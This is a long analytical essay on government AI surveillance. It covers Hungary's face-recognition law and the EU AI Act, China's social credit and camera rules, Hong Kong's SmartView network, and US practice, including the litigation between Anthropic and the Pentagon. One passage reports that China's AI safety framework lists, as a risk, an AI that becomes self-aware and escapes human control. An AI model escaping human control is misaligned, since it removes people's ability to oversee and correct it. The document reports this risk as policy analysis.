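Hungary has come closest to testing the ban. In March 2025 its parliament, in which Viktor Orbán's party had a large majority, rushed through amendments that banned any assembly "depicting or promoting homosexuality" in breach of its child-protection law. In practice this meant Pride marches. Anyone who attended one risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*, a digest of rule-of-law news. The amendments also let police use face recognition for all petty offences, including jaywalking, rather than only for those that could lead to detention.

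EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, an analysis by digital-rights campaigners, explains how the search works. Police take a still image, probably from their own film of the crowd, and send it to a system at the state forensic institute. The software compares the face with a register drawn from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of them may be the suspect. Under the institute's standard procedure, two experts must independently agree on a match. The automatic procedure for petty offences does not involve these experts.

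The campaigners argue that this amounts to live recognition. An officer with a direct connection to the system could send in a marcher's picture and receive possible names while the march was still going on, which would not be a significant delay under the Commission's test. This argument is persuasive if the police worked that way, but the campaigners were relying on their reading of Hungarian law and had asked the police to confirm it. They also argue that the law itself breaks the Act because it does not rule out live searches. This argument is weaker because the clause bans using live recognition, and police can abuse most powers if nobody stops them.

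Hungary would have gained little by arguing that attending a march is a petty offence, not a crime, and that the search was therefore not law enforcement. EU data-protection law draws nearly the same line between police work and everything else. The ban can apply if petty offences count as law enforcement, and otherwise the GDPR applies, with its own strict limits on biometric data. heise online's *Pride parades* reports the view of Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, that a plea of national security would not have saved the law either.

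The Commission was more cautious. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the answer depended on whether the police used the software live or after the event. That is a fair reading of the Act, but only the Hungarian police had the facts needed to settle the question.

The police banned that year's Budapest Pride, but it went ahead. ECNL took part in the campaign, and its *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* puts the crowd at a record 200,000 to 300,000. It also reports that people saw facial recognition vans there and at a march in Pécs. These sightings do not establish whether or when the police matched faces. The turnout shows that the threat of identification does not always keep people at home, though the ban itself probably drew many who would not otherwise have marched.

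ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) reports that three groups called on the Commission in September 2025 to start infringement proceedings, through which it can take a member state to the Court of Justice. According to ECNL, Hungary's use of face recognition was still unchallenged a year after the law passed.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and in June prosecutors dropped their charges against the organisers of the two marches, as Wahl (2026) reports in *Hungary*. By then the Court of Justice had ruled against the 2021 law on portraying homosexuality to minors, on which the march ban depended, but that case was not about face recognition. The police allowed the 2026 march even though the law behind the previous year's ban was still in force, according to Czene (2026) in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest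 Pride-ot*.

On 13 October 2026 Hungary's new parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child-protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). That should leave the ban on marches with little to apply to. But the power to use face recognition for petty offences comes from separate laws, so unless parliament repeals it too, the police could use it against people at any other assembly they ban.

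## Does the European ban on social scoring describe anything China does?

The AI Act's ban on social scoring is more clearly aimed at a foreign country than its ban on live recognition. In June 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal-market commissioner, said that China used social scoring "to control individuals" and that the EU proposed to ban it. The Act never mentions China, but the legal scholar Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, treats Breton's statement as openly acknowledging that the EU had China in mind.

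China has no national score for its citizens. The ban's wording fits a few local experiments that the central government has since stopped, and it fits some European welfare systems at least as well.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(c) applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time. The system must judge them by their social behaviour or by personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. The resulting score must also lead to worse treatment that meets at least one of two tests:

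1. Unrelated context: the treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
2. Disproportionate treatment: the treatment is unjustified, or too harsh for the behaviour.

A city that moved families down the housing list because an AI system had marked them as careless with library books would meet both.

The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission counts even an extra fraud check triggered by a score as unfavourable treatment. The ban can still apply when a human makes the final decision, if the AI's output played a sufficiently important part in it. But software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act, and scores for companies are mostly outside the ban. The Act's preamble also protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, such as deciding whether a borrower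 can repay a loan.

"Social behaviour" is a very broad term, which the Commission takes to include paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules. Genicot concludes that almost any AI score of a person meets the first half of the definition, so whether the ban applies depends almost entirely on how somebody uses the score.

The Commission's narrower 2021 draft banned scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, and only if it rated people's "trustworthiness", a word that also appears throughout Chinese policy documents. European data-protection authorities asked for the ban to cover private firms as well. National governments agreed to this in November 2022 and Parliament in spring 2023. The final text mentions neither public authorities nor trustworthiness.

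The data-protection authorities' request is enough to explain why the ban was extended to private firms. Lawmakers may have realised that the Chinese system was not what they had imagined, but Breton was still naming China months after governments had accepted the extension.

### Files and blacklists

China's social credit system is a collection of compliance records, blacklists and local schemes. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the German think tank MERICS, it grew out of attempts in the 1990s to help banks lend to people and small firms with no financial history. By 2014, when the central government published a six-year plan for it, officials wanted it to help enforce laws in general, including those on food safety and pollution. Forty-seven institutions helped shape it.

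China's social credit system mainly targets companies. Agencies file each company's permits, penalties and irregularities under its identification number. They also issue separate ratings, with five grades for tax alone, according to the law firm CMS. A company with low ratings can expect more inspections and more trouble getting approvals. Article 5(1)(c) would not cover most of this even in Europe, because the ban protects people, not firms.

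Blacklists affect individuals more directly. The most important is the court list of people who could obey a judgment, usually by paying a debt, but refuse to. They are banned from flying, taking high-speed trains, staying in expensive hotels or sending their children to costly private schools. Other agencies add their own penalties, following the official principle that someone who proves untrustworthy should face restrictions everywhere.

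In the 28 cities the government chose as models, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries concerned court judgments. *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that the number of individuals on the court blacklist fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade.

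China's social credit system used basic technology when MERICS studied it. Officials often kept records in Excel, and for various sector blacklists only 10% to 25% of entries reached the central databases. MERICS called the system the least digitised of China's monitoring systems.

### The point schemes

The popular image of a citizen score is closest to the truth in a handful of cities. Some of them began testing points systems for residents in the early 2010s, and in 2016 the central government said it would explore the idea. Brussee describes several of these pilots in *China's social credit score*. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng deducted them for littering and jaywalking. Suzhou planned to penalise people who cheated in online games, but never did.

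Critics in China, including official media, complained that the schemes restricted people's legal rights or tracked conduct unrelated to credit. By 2019 the central authorities had declared that cities could not use scores to punish citizens, and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. Further restrictions in December 2021 limited the kinds of behaviour the system could record. Rongcheng revised its scheme that year so that residents had to apply to join and could only earn rewards.

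The surviving schemes resemble airline loyalty programmes, with benefits such as cheaper bus fares. Few people use them. MERICS found that about 15% of residents had activated an account in Hangzhou, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu, and even fewer used it regularly.

In 2025, however, Beijing Review answered "yes" to the question of whether China tracks citizens' behaviour and gives them a social credit score. It mentioned deductions and penalties for traffic offences and for smoking on high-speed trains, but described no national score. The only numerical scale in the article, from 350 to 950, belongs to Sesame Credit, a private rating run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. The article seems to conflate the official system with local schemes, as many foreign accounts do.

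Recent rules both limit the system and extend it. Beijing Review reports that a central guideline issued in March 2025 forbids the excessive use of personal data in credit evaluations and the use of information unrelated to credit. The guideline also calls for a system that covers every type of entity and all aspects of social and economic development. That same month, two central agencies issued an updated catalogue of the data officials may record and a 37-page list of the penalties they may impose, with the legal basis for each. CMS notes that revised drafts of both followed in February 2026.

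Since 1 April 2026, new rules on "credit repair" have set time limits for blacklist records. For companies, the most serious records stay public for one to three years, and the least serious for three months at most. On 2 April, the government published a plan for a unified evaluation of every company's credit status. CMS expects a single company score to follow, so China may eventually have a universal score for businesses rather than people. A general social credit law has made no visible progress since the government published a draft in 2022.

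### A ban on something imaginary?

Brussee, an analyst at MERICS, calls the citizen score "more bogeyman than reality". He argues that the central authorities tried something like it and found they did not want it. Most Chinese people already behave as the state wishes, and the state has more efficient covert tools for suppressing dissidents. He thinks foreigners often use social credit as a metaphor for their own anxieties about technology, which distracts them from the surveillance people in China actually face.

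His complaint is about public debate, but it is easy to extend to the text of the Act. In one of the Commission's examples of a forbidden system, a municipality scores its residents' trustworthiness, marking them down for late library books, too little volunteering or putting the rubbish out on the wrong day, and then withdraws their benefits. In another, a government rates all its citizens on their social lives, purchases and online activity. The Commission names no country in either example, but both closely resemble the popular picture of China.

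If lawmakers were guarding against an imaginary system, their purpose gives courts little help in applying the ban to real ones. The test of unrelated context, for example, is hard to apply. A borrower's friends on social media may well help to predict whether she will repay a loan, so the data are statistically related to credit, but people object because they don't want banks to look at their friends. The Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment. China's published catalogues are more precise in one respect, because they name the permitted data and penalties in advance, though officials can rewrite them.

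The strongest argument that the ban does describe something China does begins with the blacklists, which penalize people in one part of life for conduct in another. MERICS reports that some state schools refused pupils because their parents were on the debtors' list, and that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with compulsory Mandarin teaching. During the pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for posting a video of an ambulance. Companies that had failed to pay small fines, in one case 600 yuan, appeared on the same list as firms that had defaulted on loans of a billion yuan.

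A ban can also be preventive. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids the reproductive cloning of human beings, although nobody is known to have done it. Suining and Rongcheng show that some local officials will try scoring if they can, and joining records is getting easier. China's central government stopped them, but it could reverse that decision. It has accepted a UNESCO recommendation against social scoring, but the recommendation is not binding.

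This is a good defence of having a ban. However, the Chinese system that best fits the ban's wording may be the police platform in Xinjiang, which is separate from social credit. Police use of medical and utility records to detain people there appears to meet both tests. The Commission exempts police scoring only where the data are relevant to crime and the treatment is proportionate. The main doubt is whether the platform's fairly simple rules for choosing suspects would count as AI.

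### Applying the two tests

European law does not govern Chinese courts, and if an EU country copied their debtor blacklist, it would probably escape the ban too, because a judge puts people on the list and no AI system scores them. If AI did choose the names, it would be hard to apply the ban's test of whether people are penalised in an unrelated context. Flights and hotels have little to do with an unpaid debt, but a person who can afford them can perhaps afford to pay the creditor. That defence does not cover a state school that turns away a debtor's child. The restrictions also look disproportionate for someone who owes 600 yuan, though reasonable for someone hiding a fortune.

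An early Rongcheng-style score is the closest match. If AI rated residents partly on jaywalking and littering, and the city then cut their benefits, the scheme would meet both tests and match the Commission's municipal example almost word for word. If clerks instead added up the points from a fixed table, the ban would not apply, even if the result were unfair. A scheme that only gave rewards might also be banned, since the Commission says that favouring some people can mean treating others worse, though it is unclear whether a cheaper bus ticket would be enough.

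Whether the ban covers AI used to detect welfare fraud depends on the data. An agency may use AI to check claims against relevant records it collected lawfully, but not to estimate the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or from behaviour on social media. Another of the Commission's examples closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk profiling helped drive families into debt. The campaign group CAIDP has also named welfare algorithms in Rotterdam and France as cases of concern. But in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under the ban, so nobody has tested these readings in practice.

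A bank can normally use a credit score based on income and debts to decide on a loan, although the Act classes such systems as high-risk. In the United States, Canada and Britain, landlords, employers and car insurers have also consulted credit scores, and Genicot argues that the ban could cover such uses in the EU. An employer who rejected a cleaner over an old credit-card debt would be an easy case for applying the ban. A landlord has a better defence, because a record of missed payments is some evidence of whether a tenant will pay the rent, and the Act does not specify how closely the context in which a score is used must relate to the one the data came from.

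## How does China justify and regulate the same technology?

Chinese official texts treat cameras in public places as a government service, like street lighting. The *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), reproduced on lcbackerblog, classify cameras on main roads, bridges and squares as public infrastructure, and local governments pay for them from their ordinary budgets.

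China's rules on public video surveillance came into force on 1 April 2025, and its rules on face recognition on 1 June. They put real limits on how companies can use facial data. Some of the same principles apply to the police, who mostly judge their own compliance.

### Security as a public service

China's government justifies surveillance first as part of the state's duty to protect its people. The National Security Law of 2015 makes the people's security the purpose of national security work. On this view, a government that can't stop thieves and kidnappers has failed its citizens, and a camera that helps catch them is a public service. The State Council, China's cabinet, presented the video regulations as a way to protect privacy better while safeguarding public security, and did not suggest that the two aims might conflict.

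Officials also regard order as a condition of development. In February 1989 Deng Xiaoping told President George H. W. Bush that China needed stability above all and could achieve nothing without it. The Cultural Revolution, when political turmoil set the country back years, was still a recent memory. If disorder can do that much damage, preventing it benefits everyone, and officials will see a demonstration more as a danger than as the exercise of a right.

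The 2015 law requires every citizen, company and social organisation to help maintain national security. The video regulations apply this duty to the operators of places such as shopping centres, schools and hospitals, who must install and run the cameras that cover areas important to public security. Officials guide where the cameras go, and operators must cooperate when the police inspect them.

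A British minister could make much of the same argument, but the Chinese version differs mainly in how much it counts as security. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it covers theft as well as threats to the state. The 2015 National Security Law calls political security the foundation of national security work, which in practice includes the Communist Party's hold on power, and the video regulations place the camera system under the Party's leadership. Identifying a pickpocket and identifying someone who has unfurled a banner against the Party can therefore both count as public security, although the good case for the first doesn't justify the second.

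### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

China built its police camera network mainly through two programmes. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, started Skynet in the mid-2000s to cover cities. Sharp Eyes later extended coverage to the countryside and linked existing cameras. Its name comes from a Mao-era saying that the masses have sharp eyes. In some villages in Shandong province, residents could watch the street cameras on their own televisions and raise an alarm. In 2015 nine central agencies set a 2020 target for cameras to cover all key public areas, share one network and work at all hours.

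Figures for the number of cameras in China vary widely because they cover different kinds of cameras. In 2017 China Central Television, the state broadcaster, reported that Skynet had more than 20 million cameras, or about one for every 70 people. The market-research company IHS Markit estimated that the country had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2016, roughly one for every eight people, but its count included private ones, such as those above shop tills, which may never send a picture to the police. Both figures are about a decade old.

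The number of cameras does not show how many can recognise a face, or how well. In December 2017 the BBC reporter John Sudworth let the police in Guiyang add his photograph to their list, then set off through the city. They stopped him after seven minutes. The police had agreed to the test beforehand, so it shows only what the system could do under good conditions.

### A lawsuit against a safari park

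Companies adopted face recognition too, and people could object to that more openly. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a local safari park and let the park record his fingerprints for entry. That autumn the park told passholders that it had switched to face recognition and would not admit anyone who did not register their face, and Guo sued.

In November 2020 a district court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan, then about $160, and ordered the park to delete his facial data. In April 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprint data too. The rulings in this well-known case were narrow. Guo won largely because the park had changed the terms of a contract he had already paid for, and neither court ruled that parks may not use facial recognition at their gates.

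Broader rules followed in 2021. In July, the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to treat unlawful face recognition in hotels, shops, stations and similar places as a violation of personal rights. It exempted face recognition used in public places for public security, provided the use followed state rules. The Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy law, took effect that November.

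### What a company may do with a face

Guo would have an easier case today under the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security. A company may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. It must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses, so the park would have to keep a card reader or something similar at the gate.

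Before scanning anyone's face, a company must tell people who it is, why and how it will use their facial data, how long it will keep the data, and how this could affect them. It must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need, and it must choose the method that affects people least. If it relies on consent, it must get that consent separately and let people withdraw it. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian must agree. The company must keep facial data on the device and not send it over the internet, unless a law provides otherwise or the person has separately consented.

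A company that stores the faces of at least 100,000 people must file with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days. It must disclose its purpose, the number of faces, its security measures and its assessment of the effects on privacy. The requirement would apply to a large retail chain or a popular app. The manager of a housing estate with 5,000 residents would not have to file, but would still have to do the assessment and offer residents a way to enter without facial recognition.

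Under Article 13, face recognition devices in public places must be necessary to maintain public security, cover a reasonably defined area and have clear signs. These conditions should stop a car showroom from recognising returning customers to guess how much they might spend. A supermarket that looks for known shoplifters has a better argument, because preventing theft can plausibly count as public security, a term the measures do not define. No one may install the devices in hotel bedrooms, public baths, changing rooms or toilets.

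The measures do not apply to research or to the training of algorithms, which is a large gap. A developer who collects faces to improve a recognition system can ignore them, but must still follow the privacy law. The measures also encourage companies to check identities through the national population database and a state online identity service, so that fewer faces are collected by others. This is a sensible protection against leaks, because thieves have fewer databases to steal from. But it also makes companies more dependent on state-run systems and could give the state a record of where people have identified themselves.

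### Where cameras belong

The video regulations divide up the country by who may install a camera:

| Place | Who may install cameras |
|---|---|
| Main roads, bridges, tunnels, squares | Local government, according to an official plan |
| Shopping centres, schools, hospitals, parks, stations, trains | The operator, to official standards |
| Other public places | Only someone responsible for security there |
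| Hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets, changing rooms | Nobody |
| Private premises | The regulations set no such limit, but the camera must not infringe other people's rights |

Every camera in a public place must be necessary for public security and marked by a visible sign. Operators of the main systems must register them with the local police, giving their location and the number and type of cameras. They must also record who looks at the footage and why. These rules help protect people from a guard who sells recordings or a landlord who films his tenants.

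Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete it once it has served its purpose, unless another law requires longer storage. The minimum helps investigators, who may not learn of a crime until weeks later, whereas a rule meant only to protect privacy would set a maximum. The fines are modest. Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress puts the highest at 20,000 yuan, or about $2,760. People who move or dismantle an official camera without permission can also be fined.

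The regulations do not mention face recognition. They define a video system by its ability to collect, transmit, display and store images, and do not cover what software may do with the images afterwards. The facial recognition measures fill part of this gap, but they contain no separate rules for live police searches, no list of crimes that would justify such a search and no limit on the length of a watchlist.

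### Who checks the police?

Neither the privacy law nor the video regulations exempt the police by name, and the privacy law expressly applies to state bodies. Under its Article 34, they may process personal information only within their legal powers and only as far as their duties require. The video regulations repeat this for officials who retrieve footage, so a Chinese police officer who searches recordings for a former girlfriend is breaking the law.

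Exceptions in the rules give the police their freedom. The privacy law does not require consent when a state body is carrying out its legal duties, and Article 35 lets the body withhold notice if giving it would impede those duties. Other laws and regulations on notice and storage override the facial recognition measures, as do other national rules on identity checks. Article 26 of the privacy law limits the use of images from public places to public-security purposes unless the person agrees to another use. This seriously restricts a shopping centre but hardly restricts the police, whose work is public security.

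Suppose somebody leaves leaflets criticising the government in a city square. The local authority is allowed to have cameras there and has put up the required signs. An officer investigating the leaflets retrieves the recordings, compares the face with a state database and gets a name. He need not tell the person if that would hinder his work. Neither of the 2025 instruments requires a judge or anyone else outside the police to approve the search. If the leaflets count as a threat to public security, the officer has probably complied with both instruments.

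Supervision is mostly internal. The video regulations require the police to monitor their own staff. A higher police unit or another responsible department is in charge of correcting abuses and disciplining those involved. Anybody may report misconduct, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. The police also register other people's cameras, inspect them and impose fines.

Internal supervision can work against an officer who sells footage, since the sales embarrass his superiors and bring them no benefit. It offers little protection when the superiors ordered the search themselves, as with the police platform in Xinjiang. The EU requires a judge or an independent authority to approve a live search, but the Chinese rules have no such requirement.

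### The dangers on China's official list

China also publishes an official account of AI's risks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. Both are technical guidance, not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* outlines three groups of risks. The first comes from the technology itself, such as biased training data or leaks of personal information. The second comes from its use, including deepfakes and help with nuclear or biochemical weapons. The third covers wider effects, from lost jobs to an AI that develops self-awareness and escapes human control.

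The second version is more detailed and adds practical measures, including kill switches and shared risk databases. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see in it growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Chinese officials therefore share some fears with Western researchers who worry about catastrophic AI.

Geopolitechs' outline does not list state surveillance of citizens among the risks. The closest item is the leaking of personal data, but a secure police database can still help to suppress dissent. The full framework may still cover surveillance, since an outline can omit minor entries. But the omission would fit the rest of the list, where the danger comes from faulty models, criminals, careless users or the AI itself, and the government's role is to manage it. The European AI Act treats the police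 as a possible source of danger too.

### Hong Kong turns on face recognition

The mainland's 2025 rules do not apply in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system. On 16 November 2026, Hong Kong police activated face recognition on SmartView, a camera network they launched in 2024. Blick's *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (2026) reports that the network has more than 5,000 cameras. Zhao's *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts the number above 10,000. The police plan to have 60,000 by 2028.

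Hong Kong's official justification is close to the mainland's. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page lists national security as the first purpose, ahead of preventing and detecting crime. It also notes that police in Britain, Germany and Japan use public cameras, but the comparison is about cameras in general, not face recognition. The police commissioner, Joe Chow, called the new functions a guarantee for law-abiding citizens. In an earlier television interview, reported in The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HKs CCTV network*, he said, "The more cameras, the better," and confirmed that he was aiming for the camera density of mainland cities.

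The police explained the system at a briefing on 5 November. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports by the anoni.net community, describes two uses. Officers can search recordings for a suspect's face, or have the system alert them when a particular person passes a camera. In an October trial, the police used a photograph to find a missing care-home resident in their eighties less than 90 minutes after the alarm was raised.

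Searching for one person at a time also reduces errors. Suppose 60,000 cameras each saw 10,000 faces a day. At the false-alert rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for one product in Britain, a search for a single face would produce about six false alerts a day, while a watchlist of 18,000 people would produce about 105,000. Hong Kong's police say they lack the computing power to run recognition on every camera at once, which limits such searches for now, though they could buy more.

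An officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use. Zhao reports that only a few trained officers will have access, that the system will log every operation, and that a human will review whatever it flags. The police will keep footage for up to 31 days and facial recognition data for up to 180 days.

The longer period, 180 days, deserves more attention than it has had. Reports in the digest disagree about whether the data kept for that long are only times and places or also include pictures of faces. The police reportedly defended the period by saying that some cases date back six months or a year. That reason makes most sense if the system stores information about people nobody was looking for when they walked past. If so, officers could reconstruct part of an ordinary resident's movements long after deleting the footage. British guidance, by contrast, requires the software to delete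 a passer-by's template immediately if there is no match.

The police also want to connect cameras in shopping centres, starting with four centres around the end of 2026. Hong Kong's security secretary has said the public may not need separate notice, and according to the SmartView page, signs near such cameras are up to the property owner. Mainland law is stricter on this point and requires clear signs wherever face recognition equipment operates in public.

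Police credit SmartView with 2,192 solved cases and 2,831 arrests by the end of October. Nieuws.nl's *Hongkong voert AI-gezichtsherkenning in op straat* (2026) attributes nearly 3,000 arrests to the AI functions, but Blick attributes them to the cameras, and the police had only tried out face recognition by the end of October. The figures are therefore almost no evidence of what face recognition adds.

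Critics are more concerned about who controls the system. Nieuws.nl reports that several organisations have warned of automated censorship and the suppression of dissent before it can spread. Eric Lai of the Georgetown Center for Asian Law told the news agency AFP that no independent watchdog effectively oversees Hong Kong's police and that the city has no clear rules on how they may use AI (Jamaica Observer, 2025). The safeguards announced since then only partly address his concerns, because they are internal procedures that the police can change.

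The privacy commissioner could provide an outside check. In general guidance issued in October 2025, the commissioner said that people do not normally expect cameras to identify and track them, so anyone using cameras this way needs a strong justification. An officer said the commissioner had found "absolutely no problem" with connecting the shopping centres, but the anoni.net community had found no public statement from the commissioner's office by 8 November.

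A search for a missing pensioner would also be lawful in many European countries. A harder case is a search for someone wanted under Hong Kong's national security laws, which an inspector can approve by the same procedure. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, after the huge protests of 2019, and the city added further offences in 2024.

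## How do the United States, Britain and other governments use these tools?

Several democracies use AI surveillance, though many people think of it as something the West forbids and the East builds. EU law and China's camera networks fit that view. But American federal agents scan faces and buy personal data under few legal limits, and British police scan millions of passers-by a year. In India, also a democracy, the police adopted face recognition years before parliament passed a general data-protection law. Hong Kong's police defend their cameras by pointing to Britain, Germany and Japan, and the comparison is fair if it covers only cameras.

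Countries differ more clearly in who can stop a government from using its tools. A court, a legislature or a city council may be able to, and in one American dispute a supplier tried to.

### What American law leaves open

The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. Much AI surveillance is exempt from this rule because the courts do not count it as a search.

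Under the third-party doctrine, which the US Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to a bank or a phone company. The court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Several federal agencies concluded that the ruling does not apply to data they buy. If a weather app sells its users' locations to a data broker, for example, an agency can buy them without the warrant it would need to demand similar records from a phone company. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to end this practice, but the Senate never passed it.

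The other gap concerns public places, where police may use a camera to record whatever an officer standing there could see. This rule made sense when following one man for a month took a team of detectives, but cameras and software can now follow a whole town for that long. Some judges have recognized this difference. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against the Baltimore police over a plane that photographed most of the city by day, because the pictures let officers reconstruct where people had been. But that court's decisions bind only five states, and judges have been much more willing to accept ordinary street cameras.

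Congress has never passed a general law on police face recognition. Some cities have their own rules, but these cannot bind federal agents. San Francisco was the first, banning its departments from using the technology in 2019.

### Immigration enforcement

Immigration agents have taken full advantage of this freedom. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. Agents use it to check whether someone is allowed to be in the country, but the search is one-to-many, which raises the risk of error. According to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026), ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. Many local police officers could then run the same kind of check.

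How much officers trust a match matters as much as how often matches are correct. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told lawmakers its agents could treat a match as definitive and ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. British guidance and EU law, by contrast, require people to check a live match before acting on it.

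The US administration says it needs such tools to find and remove people who are in the country illegally. Its records also cover people who only came to watch ICE operations. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) uses court records from Maine to show how ICE's data on a person can reach Customs and Border Protection, the agency that screens travellers. The data-analysis company Palantir is expanding the case-management, biometric and analytical tools that work with such records.

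Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) reports that three people who had observed immigration enforcement sued the Department of Homeland Security in July 2026. They allege that it illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of trusted-traveller programmes, which speed up border checks. Their allegations illustrate how, once two agencies share a file, a note that one makes about a bystander can affect how that person is treated at the airport.

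Cushing's *Border patrol stories* discusses an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime. The third-party doctrine leaves bank records open to this kind of use. In the EU, the ban on predicting crime solely from a profile might well apply, but American federal law has no equivalent.

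Cities and states have pushed back mainly against number-plate cameras. Illinois forbids sharing plate data for immigration enforcement, but in August 2025 a state audit found that Flock Safety had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras. Evanston, a Chicago suburb, ended its contract with the company that month. Austin, Texas, had already let its contract lapse, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract in December.

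These are a few of the more than 6,000 places in the network. When a city leaves, its cameras are no longer included in federal searches, but its residents still pass other towns' cameras on the way to work. State laws cover more places, but they work only if someone checks that the company obeys them.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Where the law sets few limits, a supplier can try to set some by contract. Anthropic tried this with the American military, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. The contract terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.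 Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or change or shut down a model it had delivered.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until the afternoon of the 27th to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let him compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later said that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

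Anthropic refused on 26 February. In his statement, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. He cited the government's power to buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A promise to obey the law would not have ruled out those purchases. Anthropic's own restriction would not have protected foreigners.

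The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hours later Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. Supply-chain designations usually target hostile suppliers who might sabotage equipment. Anthropic was the first American company to receive one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

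Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the government's measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: government wins, 2–1 |
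| Designation | Set aside | In force |
| Latest position | Government's appeal against the March injunction still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court pending in November |

In August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also held that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk as defined in the law before her, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". An email sent on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, counted against the Pentagon. In it, the official who had written the case against Anthropic told Amodei that "we are very close here" on the contract.

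The judges in Washington applied a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they read it as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

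Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

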